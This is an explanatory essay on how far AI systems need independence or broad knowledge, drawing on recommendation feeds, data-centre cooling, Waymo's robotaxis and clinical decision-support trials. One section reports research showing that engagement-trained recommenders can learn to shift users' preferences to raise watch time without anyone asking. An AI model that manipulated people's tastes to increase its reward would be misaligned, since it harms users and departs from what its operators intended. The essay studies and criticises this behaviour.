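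Broad knowledge matters when the useful option isn't among those the system was given. GPT-5's extra ingredients, Ginkgo's repairs to its solutions and the odd stretch of viral DNA all depended on knowledge that nobody had thought to build into the experimental loop. But a chatbot could have suggested the same ingredients to a biologist, and Ginkgo's staff decided which ones to buy.

The work also doesn't divide neatly by stage. Zhang (2026), in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, argues from social science that researchers can delegate only part of each stage to AI, because every stage mixes routine work with tacit knowledge. This fits the A-Lab, where software could handle measurement except for the crystals that mattered most, which needed an experienced person's judgment. A company will therefore probably do better to ask which decisions within each stage need an expert than to ask which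 stages to automate.

The enzyme search also required independence, because it involved far more open-ended judgements than people could make, but that kind of work is mostly done on computers. Laboratory experiments are slow enough that a few people can usually keep up with the unplanned decisions.

How much time better AI can save depends on how long the other steps take. If the battery company takes a day to plan each round of tests and a day to run it, instant planning halves the total time. If running a round instead takes six months of charging and discharging cells, it saves about 0.5%. Cell-free reactions at Ginkgo usually ran for 20 hours, but for up to 30 when other projects were using the machines, and improving GPT-5 would not have shortened that wait.

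Protein design already shows the same imbalance between fast analysis and slow laboratory work. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude analysed a contract laboratory's raw chemical data in about 20 minutes per file set and matched the laboratory's purity figure to within a tenth of a percentage point. Claude also designed small proteins that bind to chosen targets, but two outside firms had to make and test them. Making and testing proteins still takes weeks regardless of the software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Better designs can reduce the number of rounds, which may be worth a great deal when each one takes weeks, but a laboratory needs faster assays or more machines to shorten each round.

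## Recommendation feeds, industrial control and driverless cars

A video app gets feedback on each clip within seconds, because the user either watches it or swipes past, while a battery laboratory may wait six months to find out whether it chose the right mixture. Companies have therefore been able to run closed loops in their feeds for years, with nobody approving each choice. Some cooling plants and driverless cars now work the same way. These systems act independently, but people fix the target and the kinds of action available, so they show how much value independence can add without breadth.

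### How a feed chooses

A social media service has far too many posts to examine them all whenever somebody opens the app, so it narrows them down in stages:

1. Fast, rough programs pick perhaps a thousand candidates out of many millions, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts that similar users liked.
2. A neural network predicts how likely the user is to respond to each candidate in various ways, such as liking it or replying.
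3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by score.
4. Ordinary code removes posts that break the rules, mixes in advertisements and displays the top of the list.
5. The service logs what the user does.
6. Engineers retrain the network on the new logs, and the loop starts again.

Real systems often have more stages. *TGR* (2026) reports that Tencent's media platform ranks its candidates twice before it blends, filters and applies business rules. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's neural network predicted ten kinds of response, including staying on a post for at least two minutes.

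The score in step 3 is

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

where each *p* is the predicted probability of one response and each *w* is the weight that the company gives it. Suppose there are only two responses, likes and replies, and a like has a weight of 1.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply has weight 2 | Score if a reply has weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
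| Photo of a friend's garden | 10% | 1% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Angry post about an election | 4% | 3% | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The garden post ranks first until the weight on replies passes 3, when the angry post overtakes it. The user and the predictions stay the same, so better AI wouldn't settle which order is right. Somebody has to decide how much a reply should count. In the weights Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 likes.

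### From the next click to the whole session

A feed that maximises clicks will favour misleading titles, because people click on them. Predicting viewing time helps, but only for one video at a time. Suppose video A holds a viewer for six minutes, after which she closes the app. Video B holds her for four minutes and leads her to two more videos, which she watches for five minutes each. Reinforcement learning can reward the choice of a video for everything that follows in the session, usually with a discount on later rewards:

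*R* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the reward from the chosen video, *r*₁ is the reward from the next one, and *γ* is a number just below 1. If *γ* is 0.9, A is worth 6 and B is worth 4 + 4.5 + 4.05 = 12.55, so the system learns to show B.

In 2019, Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described how YouTube used an older algorithm called REINFORCE to recommend videos. The system assigns each video a probability of appearing, and training raises the probability of videos that led to high rewards. Training is difficult because the data come from logs, which depend on what an earlier system showed.

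*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation from the YouTube work that illustrates the problem. Ten items give rewards from 1 to 10, but the old system showed the worst item most often and the best one least. A learner trained on these logs without correction favours the middle items, which had moderate rewards and appeared moderately often. It shows the best item less than 5% of the time. The correction weights each logged example by the new system's probability of showing that item, divided by the old system's. Rare items then count for more, and the learner finds the best one.

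*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) applies the correction over several steps of a session by multiplying the ratios. The product can grow quickly. If the new system is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices in a session, that session gets a weight of 1,024, and a few such sessions can dominate training.

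After YouTube's change, the system was trained to optimize over a longer horizon, but its range of actions stayed the same. The older system already displayed its choices without asking anyone, and the new one still only chooses videos. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites the change as a case of an agent replacing a tool, but it is good evidence for the value of longer horizons and little evidence about the value of breadth.

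### Generative recommenders

Several companies have recently replaced parts of this pipeline with models that resemble language models. Each item has a short code, and the model generates the code of the next item much as a chatbot generates the next word. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes a music service's model, which generates 1,024 likely codes, looks up the matching tracks and ranks up to 1,200 of them. This work previously took three separate stages.

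Companies usually test a new recommender by giving it to a random share of their users. *UniRec* (2026) reports a test at Shopee, an online marketplace, and *LIGE-GR* (2026) covers Instagram and Facebook. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a 15-day test on the shopping site 1688.

| Service | Comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Music service | Existing pipeline | Listening time +1.62% |
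| Tencent's media platform | Existing pipeline | Reading time +1.70% |
| Instagram Reels | Existing ranking system | Time spent +1.14% |
| Facebook Video | Existing ranking system | Time spent +0.72% |
| Shopee | Existing pipeline | Orders +4.76%, sales value +5.60% |
| 1688 | Earlier generative recommender | Sales value +3.4% |
| 1688 | Traditional recommender | Sales value +25.3% |

The 25.3% gain is much larger than the others. It comes from comparing two whole systems, and how impressive it is depends on how well the company had tuned the traditional one. Most of the other gains were measured against systems that engineers had been improving for years, so even 1 or 2% may be a real achievement.

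The Instagram figure for time spent covers only short videos, and some of the increase may be time that users would otherwise have spent in other parts of the app. The number of people who used Instagram each day rose by just 0.05%.

General knowledge can also help a recommender, even when the broad model that supplies it has only one small job. *A Cascaded Generative Approach for e-Commerce Recommendations* (2026) describes an online shop that used GPT-5 to write shopping themes and keywords, and a smaller model to remove irrelevant products. Shoppers added 2.7% more items to their carts per page view, but only 1.0% more per visit.

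### What recommendation is worth, and to whom

Two Netflix executives, Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt, wrote in 2015 that recommendations influenced about 80% of the hours people streamed. They estimated that personalisation and recommendations together saved Netflix more than $1 billion a year, mainly because fewer subscribers cancelled. YouTube's Neal Mohan said in 2018 that recommendations drove more than 70% of viewing time on the platform.

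The percentages describe how people found what they watched. Many would have found something else to watch without the recommender, so it didn't create 70 or 80% of the value. The billion dollars is closer to what an economist would want to measure, but it is Netflix's gain rather than its users'. It partly reflects the benefit to users, since subscribers who stay presumably think the service is worth the fee. Advertising revenue from a free service doesn't show even this, because its users pay no fee.

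A recommender can raise a company's revenue without necessarily benefiting users. *MetaStrategy* (2026) reports a week-long trial of a recommender on a service with hundreds of millions of daily users. Spending per user rose by 2.83%, while the number of purchases fell by a statistically insignificant 0.24%. Shoppers therefore made about as many purchases but spent roughly 3% more on each. They may have found better products or just more expensive ones.

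In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, without being told which list each tweet came from.

The tweets the algorithm chose expressed considerably more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about the other side. When Milli and colleagues asked readers whether they wanted to see tweets like these, readers rated the algorithm's choices very slightly higher overall (0.06 standard deviations) but clearly lower among political tweets (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time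 on the site, so time spent is a poor guide to what users say they want, at least in politics.

Ranking by stated preference isn't an easy fix. When Milli and colleagues reordered the same tweets by what each user said they wanted to see, anger fell. So did hostility towards the user's own side, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The reordering chose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, so a platform with millions of posts might do better. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

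### Changing the people it predicts

A recommendation feed can only choose what to show, but its choices can change what users like. Suppose a man watches cooking videos for ten minutes each and political ones for eight, but after ten political videos he becomes more interested and watches each later one for fifteen. A system that maximizes watch time on the next video alone will show him cooking. A system that maximizes it over the next 20 videos will show him politics, because cooking yields 200 minutes and politics yields 80 + 150 = 230. The system gains the extra half hour by changing his tastes, which nobody at the company asked it to do.

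Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and colleagues showed in 2022 that recommenders trained on long-term engagement can learn to shift the preferences of simulated users. They also proposed estimating such shifts before a company deploys a recommender, and penalising the unwanted ones. Session-level training rewards a recommender for the effects of its recommendations on users. Bengio and colleagues' Predictor, described earlier, would avoid this incentive altogether, because its training ignores the effects of its answers.

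It's much less clear how strongly real feeds change people. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on how much users disliked the other party, over periods of up to three months. But that study couldn't measure how an algorithm changes what people post. If angry posts get more readers, people learn to write them, and then even users with chronological feeds see more anger.

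Such effects don't depend on reinforcement learning, or even on the system acting by itself. Karnofsky used Google Maps as his example of a harmless tool. Gwern points out that its routes matter because huge numbers of drivers follow them, and that sending each driver the fastest way can slow everyone down.

The standard example of this, Braess's paradox, has 4,000 drivers and two routes. Each route combines a narrow road, which takes *n*/100 minutes when *n* drivers use it, with a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. If the city links the two narrow roads with a shortcut that takes no time to drive, every driver does best to take both narrow roads. All 4,000 do, and each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who switches back to a wide road takes 85 minutes. A map app that gives each driver the best route for that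 driver will therefore keep them all on the 80-minute route, even though it only displays advice.

### Cooling a data centre

Industrial control has fewer of these problems because equipment such as pumps has no preferences for the AI to change. In the best-known case, Google tried the same kind of AI in its data centres both as a tool and as an independent system.

In 2016, DeepMind announced that its AI had cut the cooling bill by 40%. At that stage the AI only made recommendations. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) explains that managers decided whether to follow them. Two years later Google let the AI control the cooling directly at several sites. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, describe a loop that runs every five minutes:

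1. The system takes readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use.
3. The program drops any combination it is unsure about, then picks the one that uses the least energy within the safety limits.
4. The data centre's own control system checks the instructions against a separate set of limits before it carries them out.

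Operators can switch the AI off at any time, and the plant then returns to its ordinary rules.

The operators had asked for the change. They said they had learned useful things from the recommendations, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. A new set of actions every five minutes is 288 sets a day.

Direct control saved 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later. Comparing that 30% with the 40% saved under the advisory system doesn't show that advice worked better or that removing human judgement reduced Google's savings. The engineers had deliberately given the autonomous system a narrower range of settings, so it had less room to save energy. The 30% was also an average over several sites, measured against their past efficiency, and there is no evidence that conditions at those sites matched those behind the 40%.

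The rise from 12% to 30% doesn't measure learning alone either. Gasparik and colleagues credit it to more data, but the weather also changed over the nine months, and one operator was struck by how well the AI had learned to exploit winter conditions. To measure what autonomy adds, Google would have to alternate between AI advice and direct AI control at one plant, with the same limits and similar weather, and record how many hours the operators worked.

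Later results have been more modest. In 2022, DeepMind and the building-equipment company Trane reported savings of about 9% and 13% from a similar system at two commercial sites. That year, DeepMind and Swiss physicists also used reinforcement learning to control the magnets that hold hot plasma in shape inside an experimental fusion reactor. The system adjusted the magnets thousands of times a second, which no human could do but conventional controllers already could. Even the scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve produced for Google's data centres is ordinary code that only assigns jobs to machines.

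### Driverless cars

Driving is a much harder control problem than cooling, because other people are on the road. The car still has few actions (steering, braking, accelerating and signaling), and its operator decides where it may go. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves without human supervision under certain conditions. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), no car can yet do so under all conditions.

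By September 2026, Waymo had over 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports more than 500,000 paid rides a week. But Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California that summer had no passenger aboard.

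Hubbard also mentions that Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026. The cars kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets. A practical advantage of a bounded system is that its operator can remove one part of the job and keep the rest.

The best independent safety evidence comes from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers. It counted only crashes serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police, because Waymo has to report even minor scrapes that human drivers ignore. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's overall rate was therefore 68% lower, but it was only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven few miles.

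Waymo's own, more recent figures cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets, a reduction of 82%. The human figure includes an upward adjustment because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, it would be about 2.56, and the reduction would still be 74%. Deaths are rare per mile, so Waymo hasn't driven far enough for its data to show much about them.

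Automatic emergency braking could explain part of the gap between Waymo and human drivers, but probably not most of it. Some critics argue that the results mostly show that such braking works, because Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. But emergency braking is best at preventing a car from running into the one in front, and Waymo's largest reduction was at intersections, where it had 15 crashes with injuries, compared with 404 expected from its human benchmark. Someone choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi will also care about the difference in risk, whatever causes it.

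Remote workers can still help Waymo's driverless cars in confusing situations by answering questions, such as whether a lane is closed. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Senator Ed Markey these workers don't drive the cars. Some can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but Waymo said this had happened only in training.

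Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote help in California in three months, about one every 200 miles or 73 an hour. Providing that help doesn't take many people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* says about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one worker for every 43 cars.

The arrangement depends on the cars not all requesting help at once. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. A Waymo car can treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but Waymo told California's regulator that the car may request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to cross. The company had 829 cars in the area at some point that day. If half of them had sent requests at once, 70 workers would have had about six each. Cars stalled in the streets, and Waymo suspended its service.

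Outsiders know little about how other companies use remote workers. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked Waymo and six other companies about theirs and complained of a "stunning lack of transparency" and of safety practices that varied from company to company. Without figures on how often remote workers step in, outsiders can't tell how much the cars rely on them.

### Whether robots need broader models

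Most factory robots need even less breadth than a driverless car. A welding arm can repeat a stored movement for years because engineers have designed the factory to deliver each part to exactly the same place.

A home is much less orderly. A robot that clears the table has to recognise thousands of objects, including some it has never encountered, and handle a half-full glass more carefully than a spoon. Broad training appears to help a lot. In 2023, Google DeepMind trained a robot model called RT-2 on text and images from the web as well as records of robots at work. It succeeded at 62% of tasks in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 32% for an earlier model without the web training. In 2025, Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data, though the company admitted the robot often made mistakes.

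This is evidence for broad knowledge, but not yet for broad goals. A robot can identify nearly everything in a kitchen and still have only one job, just as Drexler's translation service could have knowledge of chemistry without doing chemistry.

The argument for broad goals is mostly about cost. Homes already have excellent bounded machines, such as dishwashers, and most of the remaining housework is small, irregular jobs like loading them. Few people would want to buy and store a separate robot for each job. The obvious product is a single robot that can do them all, run by a single model that accepts any household request. The manufacturer could still limit the robot to a list of approved chores, but those limits would come from how it was deployed, and an update could remove them.

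### Whether these jobs require general agency

Bounded systems already rank feeds, cool data centres and drive taxis, so none of these jobs requires a general agent. In some of them, though, the system has to act without waiting for human approval. Shopee's recommender, for example, responds in 110 milliseconds, too fast for a person to approve its choices. A general agent wouldn't save time, since the bounded systems already react to their surroundings quickly enough.

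Broad knowledge makes shops' grocery suggestions more accurate and may prove essential for household robots. Letting a system choose its own goals and methods has no similar record of helping. The biggest known fault in recommendation feeds is the target they optimize, and an agent with more ways to increase viewing time could make that fault worse.

General agency has the most to offer where people still do the work, but how much labour it could save varies widely. With one remote worker for every 43 driverless cars, replacing those workers would save little compared with what replacing the drivers already saved. At home, people still do nearly all of the small jobs themselves, and a robot that could do any of them would save hours that no collection of single-purpose machines is likely to save at a reasonable price.

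## Decision support, and the cost of leaving the decision to a person

Most medical AI still only advises, because a wrong decision can kill a patient and a doctor makes fewer decisions than Google's plant operators, who received new advice every five minutes. The system estimates a probability, and a person decides how to act on it. This is pure tool AI, and researchers have tested it on tens of thousands of patients.

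### What a better prediction is worth

The person's share of the work is judgement, which here means weighing the possible outcomes against each other. Suppose an antibiotic spares an infected patient nine days of illness and gives an uninfected one a day of side effects. If *p* is the probability of infection, treatment does more good than harm on average when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 10%. In general, the doctor should treat when *p* exceeds

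*p** = *H* / (*H* + *B*)

where *B* is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the harm of treating someone who doesn't.

A clinic has 100 patients, 30 of whom are infected. A doctor who can't tell them apart should treat them all, which saves 9 days for each infected patient and loses 1 day for each of the others, a net saving of 30 × 9 − 70 × 1 = 200 days. The clinic then buys a model that sorts the patients into two groups of 50, with infection rates of 20% and 40%. The predictions are accurate, but both rates are above the 10% at which treatment becomes worthwhile, so the doctor still treats everyone and the model saves no additional days.

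A more accurate model puts two of the infected patients in one group of 50 and 28 in the other. The risk in the first group is now only 4%, so the doctor doesn't treat those patients. That adds 18 days of illness but avoids 48 days of side effects, so this model saves 30 days overall.

Whether a model is useful also depends on the patient's preferences. People who have reacted badly to the drug before might count its side effects as three days instead of one, which raises their threshold to 25%. The first model is useful for them because it separates a 20% risk from a 40% risk. Better predictions of infection would not show which threshold is right. An AI could ask patients how much they mind the side effects, but the patients would still decide.

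### Breast screening with one reader fewer

In traditional breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden used AI to decide which mammograms needed two readers. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read those with scores up to 9 and two read those that scored 10. Lund University says the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to look at.

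Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this arrangement or to the usual two readers without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The reading workload fell by 44%, only slightly less than it would have if the second reader had been dropped.

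*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results, which cover cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Doctors found 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out a 20% increase, the limit the researchers had set. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women who had no cancer.

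These are very good results, but it is uncertain how much the extra detections benefit patients. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably have stayed hidden for at least two years. Finding them early may save lives, or it may mean treating tumours that would never have done harm. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

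The MASAI trial saved labour by letting the AI's score determine how many radiologists looked at each mammogram. The researchers fixed the rule in advance and the software applied it. The AI was therefore a bounded system with a little independence as well as an adviser to radiologists, which is how people usually describe it.

### An adviser in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of academic training and a supervised internship treat patients of every age. In 2019 and 2020, it added reminders based on fixed rules to its electronic records. Staff adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, though Penda was also making other improvements. The rules covered only some common conditions, so Penda later added a general-purpose model.

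The resulting tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points in a visit, such as after the clinician enters a diagnosis. The model returns green for no concerns, yellow for moderate ones and red for a serious problem. The clinician has to read a red alert but can then continue without changing anything. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, a sign of a possible heart defect, and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. She credits the tool and says she would have missed the sound on any other day.

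*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI tool across 39,849 patient visits. Doctors who didn't know which group a visit belonged to reviewed a sample of 5,666 and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but this difference could be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

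A randomised trial then tested whether patients did better with AI support (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). It enrolled 9,691 patients under 103 clinical officers in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured AI, with five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more. Expert reviewers rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better. The model cost about four cents per patient, and the AI group spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics.

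Part of the explanation is that treatment rarely failed in either group, which left little room for improvement. Clinicians also seem to have wasted much of the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought 71.6% of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Some clinicians may have known things about their patients that weren't in the record, but probably not in most of those cases.

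Penda had run into this problem in the earlier study. In the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left almost as many of the underlying problems unfixed as clinicians who couldn't. Penda then coached its staff and told each of them how they compared with their colleagues, and the number of unfixed problems fell substantially. The randomised trial added no such incentives. Clinicians also found it awkward to change a plan they had already explained to the patient, so Penda moved the alerts earlier in the visit and chose GPT-4o partly for its speed.

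### Better than people, worse than the AI

Neither the Swedish nor the Kenyan trial tested the AI working alone, but laboratory experiments often do. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

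In October 2026 the same three researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, nearly all of them new (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *AutoAnalysis*, 2026). The gain from combining people with AI was 0.53 over people alone, and the loss was 0.35 against whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The exact size of the loss is uncertain, because it rests on only 171 comparisons and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage. The overall pattern is more convincing because both analyses show it.

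The choice of baseline explains much of the disagreement about human-AI teams. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Weiss, 2026) begins with the claim that evidence shows humans and AI do better together than alone. On average, teams do better than people working without AI, but not better than whichever of the person or the AI performs better alone.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same set-up for spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds.

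| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The result depends on what people do when they disagree with the AI. Suppose the person and the AI make mistakes independently, and the person's final answer is right whenever both would have been right alone and wrong whenever both would have been wrong. In the hotel review task, exactly one of them would then be right about 48% of the time. To score 69% overall, people must have sided with the right one in about 60% of those cases, but they would have been right in 69% of them if they had always followed the AI. In the bird task, people must have sided with the right one in about 86% of such cases, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves.

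In the experiments covered by Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, where people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think this is because people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. The results count against making human oversight permanent, because people add the least accuracy when the AI is most capable.

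*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes how the advantage of involving a person disappeared in advanced chess, where people play with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves the program suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

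### Ignoring, obeying and double counting

The Kenyan clinicians' main fault was ignoring good advice. Sánchez describes a similar result from Goh and colleagues, who gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. The trial didn't measure why the doctors gained so little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information, not because they distrusted the AI.

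People also accept bad advice. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the most experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, and that of the least experienced from 80% to 20%. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and deliberately made 12 of the 40 wrong, far more than a real product would get wrong, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to hospitals. A missing warning can mislead too. In a small study of ten British screening readers, their median detection rate for cancers the AI failed to mark was 39% with the AI and 71% without it.

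The third mistake is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a radiologist's patient has a 10% chance of having pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without, so the odds rise to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The AI then reports pneumonia, which it is also four times as likely to do when the patient has it. If she treats the report as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and gets 16 to 9, or 64%. But the AI analysed the same image, and if it was responding to the same shadow, its report adds nothing and the probability is still 31%.

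In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) report an experiment in which professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and double-counted information that the predictions shared with their own assessments. Showing them the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The paper concludes that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, a hospital should send each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

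The fact-checking experiment led to a similar rule. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases, and Agarwal and colleagues call the added benefit of showing the prediction negligible.

MASAI used a cautious version of this rule, in which one radiologist still read the mammograms that the AI rated low-risk. But the radiologists also saw the AI's marks, so the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from dividing the work and how much from the AI's advice.

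### When the pair does better than either

A person adds most when they know something the AI doesn't. In the radiologist experiment, contextual information improved performance, even though AI predictions didn't. A doctor who knows about a patient's surgery last month, for example, can contribute information that isn't in the image.

Advice also seems to work better when it is easy to check. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8% of patients when software marked possible growths during the procedure, compared with 40.4% without it. The doctor only had to look at the marked spot to check it. Sánchez suggests that a fluent written diagnosis is much harder to use because checking it takes nearly as much reasoning as making the diagnosis oneself, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

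Splitting the task also looks promising, since teams in the 2026 analysis did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. The split didn't necessarily cause the improvement, because those experiments may have differed in other ways. In the 2024 analysis, creative tasks went better than decisions, perhaps because writing a document involves routine parts that the AI can take over completely. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

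### How much time approval costs

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the most that anyone can gain by speeding up part of a process. If human approval takes a share *h* of the total time, and everything else becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

If approval takes half the time and the rest becomes ten times faster, the process runs 1.8 times as fast. The most that better software can do is make the rest instant, which would make the process twice as fast.

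Gwern applies the law to high-frequency trading, where a firm that leaves half the delay to a person will lose to a rival that doesn't. In practice, a person can't take part in the trades at all, because some opportunities last only microseconds. The firm has to set limits beforehand, such as how much the program may buy. If the program goes wrong, people have little time to intervene, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital. But a program that trades within preset limits is a bounded system, however fast it runs.

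Most decisions in a hospital or a court are different, because the person's decision takes up little of the total time. The median consultation in the Penda trial took 11 minutes with or without the tool. If a clinician spends 20 seconds of that deciding what to do about alerts, automating that decision would shorten the visit by 3%. If a civil case takes a year and the judge spends three days on the decision, an instant verdict would shorten the case by less than 1%.

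A decision often waits longer for a person than the person takes to make it. A radiologist may need only a minute for a mammogram that has sat in a queue for three weeks. AI can shorten the queue without taking over the decision, as the 44% cut in reading shows. It can also get a case to the right person sooner. In a stroke trial that Sánchez reviews, software detected blocked arteries on brain scans and a group messaging system alerted the team. Treatment began about 11 minutes earlier, and doctors still made the decision.

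Human approval takes up a larger share of a process as the other steps get faster. If a ten-day process includes one day for approval, removing the approval saves 10% of the time. Once AI has cut the other nine days to one, removing the approval saves half. An organisation that sensibly keeps a person in charge today may face much more pressure to remove them in a few years, even if that person's work hasn't changed.

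### Reasons that would survive a better AI

If trials proved that an AI made better medical decisions alone than doctors did with its help, some reasons for keeping the doctor would disappear. These are the reasons based on performance, such as the doctor's ability to catch errors, supply missing information or take over if the system fails.

Even today, these reasons are weaker than they look. In a study by Budzyń and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, Polish endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted procedures before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over those months could explain the fall, but a doctor who rarely practises is an unreliable backup. Doctors also can't see every kind of failure. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis warning system that missed two-thirds of cases in an independent check of 38,455 hospital stays. Doctors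 saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they had no good way to notice how many cases it missed. Finding such a fault takes a statistical audit, which a hospital could run whether or not a doctor approves each decision.

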